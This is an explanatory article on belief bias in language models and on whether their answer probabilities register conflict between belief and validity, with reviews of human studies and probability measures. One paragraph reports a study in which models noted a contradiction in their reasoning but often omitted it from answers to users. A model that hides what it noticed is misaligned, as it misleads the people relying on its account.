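# Do language models' answer probabilities register conflict between belief and logical validity?

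## What is a conflict between belief and validity, and why look at a model's probabilities?

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable when the task is to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1920s, and researchers have more recently found it in large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word. Studies of belief bias in models mostly count right and wrong answers. But a model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probability of the same answer can vary widely between arguments. So a model might accept a believable conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises, but give that answer a lower probability than it would if the conclusion did follow.

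### Four kinds of argument

Most of the experiments use syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories of thing. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. For example, "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, because whales would have to walk if all mammals did. A conclusion is believable if it agrees with what people know about the world, regardless of the premises. The conclusion here is unbelievable because whales do not walk, but the argument is still valid.

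Combining the two properties gives four kinds of argument. The examples below come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025), which took them from an earlier study of human reasoning.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers. (no conflict) | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk. (conflict) |
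| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. (conflict) | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects. (no conflict) |

The roses argument is the misleading one because every sentence in it is true. Its conclusion still does not follow, because needing water does not make something a flower. If we replace roses with mice, the premises remain true but the conclusion is false.

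A conflict item is an argument that is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion, like the one about whales, or is invalid but has a believable conclusion, like the one about roses. A no-conflict item, like the arguments about robins and mice, is either valid with a believable conclusion or invalid with an unbelievable one. A belief-following answer is "valid" when the conclusion is believable and "invalid" when it is unbelievable. Such answers are always right on no-conflict items and always wrong on conflict items, so only conflict items can reveal whether someone is going by belief.

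The robin and rose arguments differ in subject and wording as well as validity, and a careful experiment has to hold subject and wording constant. The classic solution comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), which built all four kinds of argument from the same few words. In one example, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true and easy to believe, but it does not follow, because the premises leave open that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the believable conclusion valid and the unbelievable one invalid.

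Believability comes in degrees, which the table doesn't show. Evans and colleagues had a separate group of people rate the conclusions on a seven-point scale. The believable ones scored near the top, but the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below the middle. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" is doubtful rather than absurd, so people's beliefs count less strongly against it than they count in favour of a believable conclusion. Researchers who work on models usually simplify this by treating true conclusions as believable and false ones as unbelievable.

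### What people do, and what the answers leave open

In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, 24 undergraduates accepted 92% of the believable conclusions, whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted 46% of the unbelievable conclusions that followed from the premises and 8% of those that did not. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 participants, showed the same pattern, but participants accepted 66% and 67% of the invalid believable conclusions, so the often-quoted 92% for these conclusions is probably high.

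Logic clearly had some influence on these people, especially when they disagreed with the conclusion. Evans and colleagues considered several reasons for the asymmetry. Perhaps people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the reasoning only when they disagree. Someone who accepts the roses argument would then never have worked out whether it is valid. Or perhaps people always weigh both validity and believability, and accept the roses argument because its conclusion is believable and the premises do not contradict it. In that case, the same person noticed the flaw, at least dimly, but went with belief anyway.

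Both accounts predict the same "yes", so counting answers cannot separate them. Psychologists therefore also measured other things, such as response time and confidence. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate on conflict syllogisms. The participants could have been slower because they sensed a clash and needed time to settle it, but the syllogisms might also simply have been harder. The same ambiguity arises with language models.

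### The same bias in models

Researchers studying language models usually use the term "content effect" for the loss of accuracy when believability conflicts with validity. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written syllogisms to people and to several language models. People and models alike answered more accurately when the content supported the logic. The models' most common error, like people's, was to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable.

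Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, put a number on the effect. They take the accuracy advantage that a believable conclusion gives to valid arguments and the advantage that an unbelievable conclusion gives to invalid ones, and average the two:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid believable − accuracy on valid unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid unbelievable − accuracy on invalid believable)]

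A content effect of 1 means that believability alone decides the answers, and 0 means that it makes no difference on average. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, judged every valid argument correctly when the conclusion was believable, but only 61% of them when it was unbelievable. It was right about 98% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and about 68% of those with believable ones. Its content effect was therefore 0.348. When Bertolazzi and colleagues had the model reason step by step before answering, the effect fell to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

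Some models have an answer bias, meaning they lean toward "valid" or "invalid" whatever the argument. The averaging keeps this bias from being mistaken for an effect of content. A program that answered "invalid" every time would score exactly zero on this formula, as it should, because it ignores content.

Cruder measures lack this protection. Poddar and colleagues subtracted accuracy on all conflict items from accuracy on all no-conflict items. Across 14 models, the gap ranged from 46.9 percentage points in favour of no-conflict items to 13.7 points in favour of conflict items. Half of their 160 syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and their totals add up only if the conclusions of those syllogisms count as unbelievable. As a result, 58 of the 78 conflict items are valid arguments. A program that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of about 52 points on this set, even if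 it had no beliefs. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its apparent belief bias may be a general tendency to answer "invalid". The two models with negative gaps both tended to answer "valid".

The top of the ranking is more secure, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room for bias of any kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99% of the conflict items correctly. Research on the problem continues. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a multilingual competition that marks down a system's accuracy according to the size of its content effect. But the strongest models now follow belief against logic so rarely that there are few wrong answers to examine. Belief-following answers on conflict items come mostly from smaller or older models, and from models that have to answer immediately,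 without writing out any reasoning.

### Two identical answers can have different probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (Wollowski, 2024, *Transformers*, lecture summary). A researcher can get an answer from these probabilities without having the model write one. In an example from Stanford teaching slides on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable, the model receives a string that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and the researcher compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A researcher can use the same method for logic by giving the model a syllogism and the words "This argument is", then comparing the probabilities of "valid" and "invalid".

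If a researcher takes the most probable word as a model's answer, the answer is "valid" whether that word has a probability of 0.95 or has 0.60 against 0.40 for "invalid". An accuracy score treats the two cases alike, as does much of the existing research. When Poddar and colleagues ran models in the setting that always picks the most probable word, their procedure recorded a confidence of 1.0 for every answer, and they list confidence among the measures that future work should add. Lampinen and colleagues did look at the probabilities, and treated the gap between the top two answers as a kind of confidence. When applied to a model, "confidence" means only a number computed from the output and doesn't imply a feeling of being sure.

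The cigarette arguments show what such a number could add. Suppose that a model sees these two, one at a time:

- No cigarettes are inexpensive, and some addictive things are inexpensive. Therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. (valid)
- No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. (invalid)

Suppose further that the model answers "valid" to both, with a probability of 0.95 on the first argument and 0.60 on the second (figures invented for illustration). Both answers follow belief, but the probabilities show that the model did not rely on the conclusion alone. The conclusion is the same sentence in both arguments, so a model that used nothing else would have given the same probability both times. Something in the premises, or in how they relate to the conclusion, shifted 0.35 of the probability from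 "valid" to "invalid". Someone who saw only the answers would miss this shift and conclude that the model had ignored the premises.

That something may have been validity, but the premises also differ in other ways. "No addictive things are inexpensive" is a stranger claim than "no cigarettes are inexpensive", and a model might become less certain of any answer after reading a strange sentence.

This raises two questions. The first is whether, among belief-following answers, a model puts less probability on its answer when the item is a conflict item than when it is not. Measurement can settle this. The second is whether the argument's validity causes any such drop. Even a large and reliable drop would not answer this question, because conflict items might be harder in ways that would make the model less certain even if it were insensitive to validity. To say that a model *registers* validity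 is to answer yes to the second question and claim that validity affects the probabilities even when it doesn't change the answer.

### Why the difference matters

Two models can both wrongly accept the roses argument for different reasons. In one, the flaw in the argument lowers the probability of "valid", but not enough to outweigh belief and change the answer. In the other, the flaw has no effect, and the model would treat any argument for the same conclusion the same way. Both models would get the same mark in a test.

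The two models need different remedies. A user who could see the first model's probabilities might treat a low one as a warning and check the argument by hand, and a developer might try to give more weight to the signal that is already there. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that models have learned some mechanism for arbitrating between an intuitive response and a logically correct one, and suggest looking for it inside them. Such a mechanism would need both responses to be present in some form. The second model has nothing to arbitrate between, and its probabilities give no warning of its mistakes. It would first have to learn, or be made, to work out validity.

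The improvement from step-by-step reasoning is consistent with two kinds of model. Validity may already affect a model's immediate answer, with the written steps helping the model act on it, or it may affect the answer only when the model writes out the steps.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that a model can detect a conflict without reporting it to the user. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes tests in which a supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. Every prompt contained a contradiction, but only about a third of responses flagged it. For Gemini and two open-weight models, the contradiction appeared considerably more often in the written reasoning than in the explanation given to the user, and sometimes a response flagged the contradiction but still adopted the text's claim. A conflict between two sources of fact differs from one between belief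 and validity, and a written remark is much easier to interpret than a shift in probability. Still, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that a conflict had no effect on a model just because the final answer shows no trace of it.

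## What did studies of people find when they measured confidence?

People's answers don't always show a conflict either, and thinking aloud rarely reveals it, because people who give the intuitive answer hardly ever mention the information that should have changed it. Researchers therefore look for signs of doubt that people don't have to put into words, mainly how long they take to answer and how confident they report being afterwards.

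### The conflict-detection method

Psychologists call this approach conflict detection, and a well-known puzzle shows how it works. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. This is a conflict problem, because intuition and arithmetic lead to different answers. In the matched control, called a no-conflict problem, the bat costs $1, so 10 cents is right.

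Suppose someone answers "10 cents" to both problems. If they overlooked the words "more than the ball", the problems would look the same to them, and they should answer both equally fast and with equal confidence. If they give the wrong answer more slowly or with less confidence, those words had some effect on them, though not enough to change the answer.

Researchers usually compare wrong answers on conflict problems with right answers on no-conflict problems and discard the rest, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) did in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*. They leave out right answers on conflict problems because people who noticed the conflict and resolved it might be unsure because of it, and a few such people could lower the average. For arguments, this means comparing belief-following answers on conflict and no-conflict items. The difference in average confidence is the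 confidence drop.

With arguments, unlike the bat-and-ball problem, confidence could drop even if nobody noticed a conflict. The belief-following answer is "invalid" for the whale argument in the previous section and "valid" for the robin argument. If people are generally less sure when they reject a conclusion than when they accept one, they would be less confident about the whale argument for that reason alone. Adding invalid arguments balances this out, because their belief-following answer is "valid" on the conflict item (roses) and "invalid" on the no-conflict item (mice).

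### Doubt about intuitive answers

In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) measured people's confidence in their answers to two kinds of problem, neither of which was a syllogism. Earlier brain scans had shown that a region associated with detecting conflict was more active on conflict problems, even when people got them wrong. De Neys and colleagues reasoned that if this activity affected people's judgement, people should be less confident in the answers they gave when the region was more active.

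The first experiment used base-rate problems, which give a description of a person and the sizes of two groups. In one example, a sample contains 995 women and 5 men, and someone picks Jo from it at random. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out with friends, listen to loud music and drink beer. Most people say that Jo is a man, although the group sizes favour a woman. The no-conflict version has 995 men and 5 women.

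De Neys and colleagues had 247 undergraduates each solve three conflict and three no-conflict problems, rating their confidence from 0 to 100% after each problem. The students gave the answer favoured by the group sizes on only 20% of the conflict problems, compared with 95% of the no-conflict problems. Their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was the same size when only wrong answers were counted. Each description appeared in a conflict problem for half of the students and in a no-conflict problem for the other half, so the descriptions cannot explain the difference.

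Guessing also can't explain why students were less confident in intuitive answers to conflict problems than in answers to no-conflict problems. If the 5% of errors on no-conflict problems were unlucky guesses, then about 10% of all answers were guesses. At that rate, guesses would make up about 6% of the wrong answers on conflict problems and about 5% of the right answers on no-conflict problems, a difference far too small to lower average confidence by 10%. The lower confidence also wasn't just a result of students learning to spot conflict problems as they went along, because it was already present in the first problems they saw.

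Suppose that Jo's description fits *k* times as large a share of men as of women. The odds that Jo is a man are then *k* × 5/995, or *k*/199. With the group sizes reversed, the odds are 199*k*. Anyone who gives the group sizes any weight should be surer of "man" in the second case, so the drop in confidence is good evidence that people took the sizes into account. It is weaker evidence about logic, because the description and the group sizes are both evidence about Jo and it is reasonable to weigh one against the other, whereas the believability of a conclusion is not evidence about whether the argument is valid.

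The second experiment gave 147 other undergraduates two conjunction problems each. In one, Bill was described as intelligent, punctual and unimaginative, and students had to say whether he was more likely to play in a rock band or to be an accountant who plays in a rock band. The first option must be at least as likely, because everyone who fits the second also fits the first. Only 24% of answers to the conflict problems were right. In the no-conflict version, the first option was that Bill is an accountant, and almost 96% of answers were right. Confidence was again about 10% lower on conflict problems. When De Neys and colleagues looked only at the first problem each student saw, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

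The second result has a simpler explanation. Both options in the conflict version include the rock band, so both fit Bill badly, while in the no-conflict version one option fits him well and the other doesn't. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) reviews this research and cites the argument that the options in conflict problems tend to be closer in probability. People might then be less sure because the choice is closer, even if they don't know the conjunction rule.

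In a third experiment, De Neys and colleagues gave both kinds of problem to 109 adolescents with an average age of 13 and 126 with an average age of 16. They expected confidence to drop less in the younger group because the ability to monitor conflict is still developing at that age. Confidence fell by 4% in the younger group and 10% in the older one. Over all the problems, the younger group's drop was small but statistically reliable. De Neys and colleagues' summary that younger reasoners did not yet show the decrease holds only for the first problem each person solved. Even on that problem, the evidence for a difference between the age groups was weak. Younger adolescents who answered a conjunction problem wrongly had an average confidence of 66%, compared with 73% for those who began with a no-conflict problem.

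### Judging the same argument by logic and by belief

Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, measured people's confidence in their judgements of actual arguments. Their first experiment used two valid forms and invalid versions of each. The valid forms were modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") and modus tollens ("if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P"), which most people find harder. Forty-five students judged 64 arguments and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 3 (certain). Average confidence was 2.35 when belief and validity conflicted and 2.50 when they did not. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.23).

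The students chose between "valid" and "invalid" on half of the trials (logic instructions) and between "believable" and "unbelievable" on the other half (belief instructions). One argument ran: if a child is happy, then it cries; suppose a child is happy; does it follow that the child cries? Under logic instructions the right answer is "valid", because the students had to assume that the first sentence was true. Under belief instructions it is "unbelievable", because happy children don't usually cry.

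The belief instructions test whether people process validity when the task doesn't require it. Students judging believability in modus ponens arguments were right 93% of the time when validity pointed to the same answer and 63% of the time when it did not. If they had gone only by what is true in the world, they should have found the conclusion about the crying child equally easy to judge whether or not it followed. Under logic instructions, accuracy fell less, from 97% to 73%. So on modus ponens, the easiest kind of argument, validity disrupted judgements of belief more than belief disrupted judgements of validity.

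In a second experiment, which used syllogisms with 84 students, confidence dropped even less, from 2.54 to 2.48 (*d* = 0.10). The table gives the averages that Trippas and colleagues report for each type of argument and question.

| Argument | Question | No conflict | Conflict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | logic | 2.59 | 2.35 | 0.24 |
| Modus ponens | belief | 2.55 | 2.45 | 0.10 |
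| Modus tollens | logic | 2.34 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| Modus tollens | belief | 2.50 | 2.38 | 0.12 |
| Simple syllogism | logic | 2.60 | 2.54 | 0.06 |
| Simple syllogism | belief | 2.57 | 2.52 | 0.05 |
| Complex syllogism | logic | 2.40 | 2.32 | 0.08 |
| Complex syllogism | belief | 2.58 | 2.55 | 0.03 |

Confidence fell in every row, including the four in which the students were judging belief. The drops appear to differ in size, but there was no reliable statistical evidence that their size depended on the question or the type of argument. The effect on accuracy varied more clearly. On complex syllogisms, conflict lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points when students judged validity and by 9 when they judged belief, the reverse of the pattern for modus ponens. Trippas and colleagues conclude that people begin to process logic and belief at the same time, and that whichever is simpler to work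 out interferes more with the other.

These averages cover both right and wrong answers, so they don't isolate the belief-following answers as De Neys and colleagues did. The first experiment also has a weakness in its materials. In the examples that Trippas and colleagues give, every conflict problem opens with a false statement, such as "If a child is happy, then it cries", and every no-conflict problem opens with a true one. The odd opening alone might have made students less confident, whatever the question. The syllogisms avoid this problem by using invented words. Nobody knows whether "All drinks are dralys" is true, so neither kind of problem has premises that sound wrong. The drop in confidence on these better-matched problems is therefore stronger evidence, and it was less than half as large as the drop in the first experiment.

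The students also didn't know which question they would face until the answer options appeared. They might have worked out both answers every time, in which case validity was more useful to them than it seems. Trippas and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the interference changed direction as the arguments became harder. They also cite two earlier studies, both co-written by Handley, which found the same interference when people judged only validity or only belief for a whole block of trials.

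### The logical-intuition hypothesis

Lower confidence in belief-following answers is hard to explain with an older theory of belief bias, which holds that belief supplies a fast answer that slower, more effortful reasoning may correct. On that theory, people who answer by belief stop before working out the logic, so they have no reason to doubt their answer. The logical-intuition hypothesis holds that simple logical structures also prompt an answer quickly and with little effort. On a conflict item, the two intuitive answers compete. The belief-based answer usually wins because it is harder to set aside, but the competition leaves the person less sure of it.

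The different kinds of evidence support the hypothesis best when taken together. The drop in confidence among wrong answers suggests that something besides intuition about the content affects people who follow that intuition. The interference with judgements of belief suggests that people process an argument's structure even when it doesn't matter to the task. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence on speed from experiments in which people had to give a first answer under a tight deadline or while holding something else in memory. They still accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones.

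In *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, Purcell, Roberts and colleagues examined answers that followed belief, both when 38 students were told to judge validity and when they were told to judge believability. When the students wrongly followed belief while judging validity, they took 1,146 milliseconds on average, compared with 916 for correct answers to no-conflict problems, and their eyes moved more often between the conclusion and the answer options. When they correctly judged believability, they were also slower and made more eye movements on conflict problems, so the argument's validity affected them even though the task only required them to follow belief.

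Purcell and colleagues did not measure confidence. They measured the students' pupils, which widen with mental effort, but found only marginal evidence of a difference on the belief-following errors. The students also saw the conclusion for three seconds before they learned which question to answer, so they had time to reason deliberately. The result is therefore better evidence that validity affected them than that it did so by intuition. Both claims assume that the students were responding to validity itself. Purcell and colleagues concede that a simpler cue in the wording might produce the competing answer, an objection that Kosourikhina and Handley develop much further.

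Supporters of the hypothesis also disagree about what people do with the second answer. People might try to suppress the intuitive answer and fail, or they might weigh the two answers and find the intuitive one more convincing. De Neys and colleagues accept that lower confidence fits both descriptions. This disagreement matters little for whether people register logic at all, because the logical answer must have some influence in both cases.

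### How the effect varies

The result that makes these findings hardest to apply to arguments comes from Frey and De Neys (2017), in *Is Conflict Detection in Reasoning Domain General?* They gave 318 undergraduates five tasks, each with two conflict and two no-conflict problems, and compared confidence in wrong and right answers as described above. Averaged over the tasks, confidence was 9.5% lower on conflict problems. The drop was 23.15% on bat-and-ball problems and around 10% on most of the others, but only 0.37% on syllogisms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the syllogisms, which included the argument about whales, tested conflict between belief and validity.

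Kosourikhina and Handley report similar trouble, describing conflict detection as "less reliably observed with syllogistic reasoning". De Neys and colleagues mention one encouraging precedent by Quayle and Ball. In that study, people who wrongly accepted invalid syllogisms were typically less confident than they were about valid ones. But Quayle and Ball did not vary whether belief and logic conflicted.

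Mixing valid and invalid arguments may be part of the explanation. Brisson and colleagues analysed response times for the two separately. Across two studies, people who wrongly rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion took 8.2 seconds on average, against 6.0 seconds for those who rightly accepted a believable one. For valid arguments containing a negation, the times were 9.7 and 6.6 seconds. Brisson and colleagues interpret these delays as signs of conflict detection, but they found no delay on invalid arguments, where the average difference was in the opposite direction. All of these averages fit a simpler rule, that people take longer to reject a conclusion than to accept one. An experiment that combined both kinds of argument, as Frey and De Neys appear to have done, might therefore show no effect because the opposite differences cancelled out.

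The drop in confidence also varies between people, and someone who shows it on one task may not show it on another. Frey and De Neys tested, for each pair of tasks, whether people who showed a drop on one tended to show it on the other. Only the link between base-rate and conjunction problems was statistically significant, and it was weak (a correlation of 0.16). Accuracy on conflict problems, by contrast, was modestly correlated across all five tasks. About 13% of the students never showed a drop on the tasks where they gave intuitive answers, and about 18% always did. Frey and De Neys caution that this spread could have arisen by chance because each task had so few problems. The average drop therefore doesn't show that every reasoner has some sense of the conflict.

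*Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) extends the doubt to harder problems. It compares base-rate problems with two more demanding tasks, one in which people may confuse a conditional probability with its inverse and one in which they must combine a base rate with new evidence. All three draw on the same knowledge of probability, so a general ability to sense conflict should appear in all three. As the tasks became more complex, a smaller share of people detected the conflict, and individuals showed little consistency across tasks. On the hardest task, whether the effect appeared depended on which errors the analysis included.

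The choice of errors matters because some wrong answers are guesses rather than intuitive answers. Guesses were too rare to matter in the first experiment by De Neys and colleagues, but they can distort the comparison on a hard task. When Trippas and colleagues had students judge the validity of complex syllogisms, the students got 29% of the no-conflict problems and half of the conflict problems wrong. Suppose every error on the no-conflict problems was an unlucky guess, and people guessed equally often on both kinds. Guesses would then make up 58% of the wrong answers on conflict problems but only 41% of the right answers on no-conflict problems. Since people are less sure of a guess, comparing these two groups would show lower confidence on the conflict problems even if nobody had noticed a conflict.

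Confidence and response time don't always show the same effect of conflict. They did in a study by Yang and colleagues, which used base-rate problems with less lopsided groups, such as 700 to 300. The 63 students were less confident in their intuitive answers to conflict problems than to no-conflict problems (77.7% against 87.0%) and slower to give them (4,993 milliseconds against 3,579). Students with a larger difference on one measure tended to have a larger difference on the other (correlation 0.42). But when Trippas and colleagues tested syllogisms, conflict slowed people by 683 milliseconds on simple ones and only 72 on complex ones, while confidence fell by about the same small amount on both. Response times alone would have suggested that conflict hardly mattered on the complex syllogisms.

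### From a person's confidence to a model's

Most of the method carries over to a language model. A researcher can give a model matched arguments, keep the answers that follow belief and compare their probabilities. Some of the difficulties are smaller with a model. De Neys and colleagues had to check that people hadn't learned to spot the conflict problems, but a researcher can give a model each argument in a separate prompt, with no record of the others. Frey and De Neys could ask each student only a few questions, whereas a model can judge thousands of arguments. Researchers can also use both kinds of instruction with a model. For example, they can ask whether a conclusion is believable and test whether the argument's validity shifts the model's answer probabilities.

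Response time can't serve as a second measure of conflict in a standard language model, because the model does much the same amount of computation for each word it produces. An immediate one-word answer takes no longer for a hard argument than for an easy one of the same length. The answer probabilities are therefore more important as evidence of conflict in a model than confidence is in people.

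In the experiments by De Neys and colleagues, people answered, turned the page, and only then rated how confident they were that "the answer you just gave was the right one". Yang and colleagues timed the rating and found that people took 2,074 milliseconds after intuitive answers to conflict problems and 1,643 after no-conflict problems, so some thinking evidently went on after the answer. A low rating might reflect a second look at the problem, or the person's awareness of having hesitated, so it doesn't prove that the person had doubts when choosing.

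De Neys and colleagues take lower confidence ratings as a sign that people know, at least implicitly, that their answer is questionable. A lower answer probability doesn't support the same conclusion about a model, because the probability is part of how the model produces the answer, not a later assessment of it. If the probability of "valid" is lower for one argument than for another, the model favoured that answer less strongly, but it need not have assessed its own answer at all.

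## How is confidence read from a model's answer probabilities?

A researcher can measure a language model's confidence from its next-word probabilities, but has to make several choices to turn them into one number. Some of these choices affect only the units, while others affect which answer counts as the model's own and therefore which items are included in the comparison.

### From the prompt to two probabilities

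The measurement starts with a prompt that stops where the answer should begin. Lampinen and colleagues told the model to assume that the first two sentences of an argument were true and to determine whether the conclusion followed from them. They then gave the argument and ended the prompt with "Answer:". The point after the colon is the answer position.

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The researcher then looks up the probabilities of the tokens of interest.

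Many models have several tokens for the same word, such as "valid" and "Valid", each with and without a leading space. Suppose that after the roses argument, which is invalid but has a believable conclusion, a model gives 0.50 to "valid", 0.10 to "Valid", 0.17 to "invalid" and 0.03 to "Invalid" (all figures for this item are invented). Adding up the spellings gives 0.60 for "valid" and 0.20 for "invalid". To deal with spelling, Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, instead keeps the prompt format consistent and checks the results with other pairs of answers, such as "True" and "False".

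A token's probability is harder to interpret when the token is only part of a word. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, point out that the token "John" may be a whole name or the start of "Johnson", so its probability is higher than that of the word "John". If a model splits "invalid" into "in" and "valid", the probability of "in" alone doesn't measure confidence in "invalid", because many other answers also begin with "in". The researcher has to multiply the probability of "in" by the probability that "valid" comes next.

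In the example, the remaining 0.20 belongs to words that are neither answer. Researchers often drop this remainder and rescale the rest to add up to 1, which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for "valid" and 0.25 for "invalid". Katz compares this to an experiment in which people must choose one of the options offered. But if 0.15 of the remainder belongs to "not", as the start of "not valid", the total probability of rejecting the argument is 0.35, and the rescaled probability of "valid" should be 0.63. If "not valid" is a more common reply to some kinds of argument than to others, ignoring it could create or hide a difference in confidence between them.

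Lampinen and colleagues scored two whole sentences, "The argument is valid." and "The argument is invalid." The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Both sentences start with the same three words, so the probabilities of those words cancel when we divide one sentence's probability by the other's. The comparison shows which word the model favours after "The argument is", even if the model would rarely start an answer that way.

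### Four measures of one answer

The table gives the four usual measures for the roses item, using natural logarithms except for the entropy, which is in bits.

| Measure | Formula | Roses item |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | *p* = P(chosen) / [P(valid) + P(invalid)] | 0.75 |
| Log-odds of "valid" | *L* = ln [P(valid) / P(invalid)] | 1.10 |
| Answer margin | *M* = ln P(chosen) − ln P(runner-up) | 1.10 |
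| Entropy | *H* = −(*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)) | 0.81 |

The log-odds are positive when the model gives "valid" a higher probability than "invalid", and negative when it gives "valid" a lower one. The margin is the absolute value of the log-odds. Both depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so multiplying both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change them. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the answers. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when two answers have half each.

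With two possible answers, the answer probability, margin and entropy rank items in the same order of confidence. With three or more, they can disagree. If three answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the margin is 0.69 and the entropy is 1.50. If the probabilities are instead 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the margin falls to 0.02, which suggests less confidence, but the entropy falls to 1.07, which suggests more.

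A signed version of the margin subtracts the log-probability of the incorrect answer from that of the correct one. It equals the unsigned margin when the model answers correctly and is the negative of it when the model answers incorrectly. The roses argument is invalid, so the model's answer of "valid" has an unsigned margin of +1.10 and a signed margin of −1.10. Lampinen and colleagues call both versions confidence. They use the unsigned margin to relate confidence to the content of the problems and the signed one to plot confidence against people's response times.

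Only the unsigned margin is suitable for measuring a drop in confidence, because using the signed margin can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model gives "valid" a probability of 0.90 on the robins argument, where that answer is right, and 0.75 on the roses argument, where it is wrong. The unsigned margin falls from 2.20 to 1.10, a drop of 1.10, while the signed margin falls from 2.20 to −1.10, a drop of 3.30. If a second model ignores validity and gives "valid" 0.90 both times, its unsigned margin doesn't drop, but its signed margin drops by 4.39. The signed margin falls further in the model that ignores validity because most of the fall comes from the second answer being wrong.

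### Correcting for answers that are likely anyway

A model may give "valid" a high probability because that word is likely after the instructions, regardless of the argument. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a general form of this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one example, a model is asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it is a rare phrase, and much of the probability it could have received goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option.

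Their solution is to measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer. They call it domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or DC-PMI:

DC-PMI(answer) = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | neutral context)

The neutral context is a short text that sets up the same kind of answer without asking the question. For "The bar closed because", the neutral context is just "because". Lampinen and colleagues used their task instructions followed by "Answer:", leaving out the argument.

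The correction changed the results substantially. Without it, several models answered "valid" to every syllogism, whatever its logic or content. Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't, but they still answered "valid" more often when the conclusion was believable. The instructions were largely responsible for the bias toward "valid", since removing them greatly reduced it and revealed strong content effects. They included the phrase "is valid", which may have made that word more likely.

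In the roses example, suppose the model gives "valid" a probability of 0.80 and "invalid" 0.20 when it sees the instructions alone. The log-odds in this neutral context are ln 4 = 1.39. Subtracting them from the item's log-odds of 1.10 leaves −0.29, so the corrected answer is "invalid". The item, previously counted as a belief-following error, now counts as correct, although the model would still be more likely to write "valid".

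The correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every item with the same instructions. The difference in log-odds between any two of these items therefore stays the same, but the correction can change which answers count as belief-following. It also can't remove the effect of competing replies whose probability varies between items, such as "not valid" when it is more likely for some arguments than for others.

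The correction does not always improve accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues report that, for the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on questions about causes and effects but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions. Lampinen and colleagues left the correction out of a simpler task, in which the answers were phrases such as "smaller than seas", because it would have removed the bias they were trying to measure. A careful study of syllogisms would report both corrected and uncorrected results.

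### Probability or log-odds

The choice between probability and log-odds can affect whether a drop in confidence is visible. The table shows how an answer's probability changes when its log-odds fall by 1.

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Probability after | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

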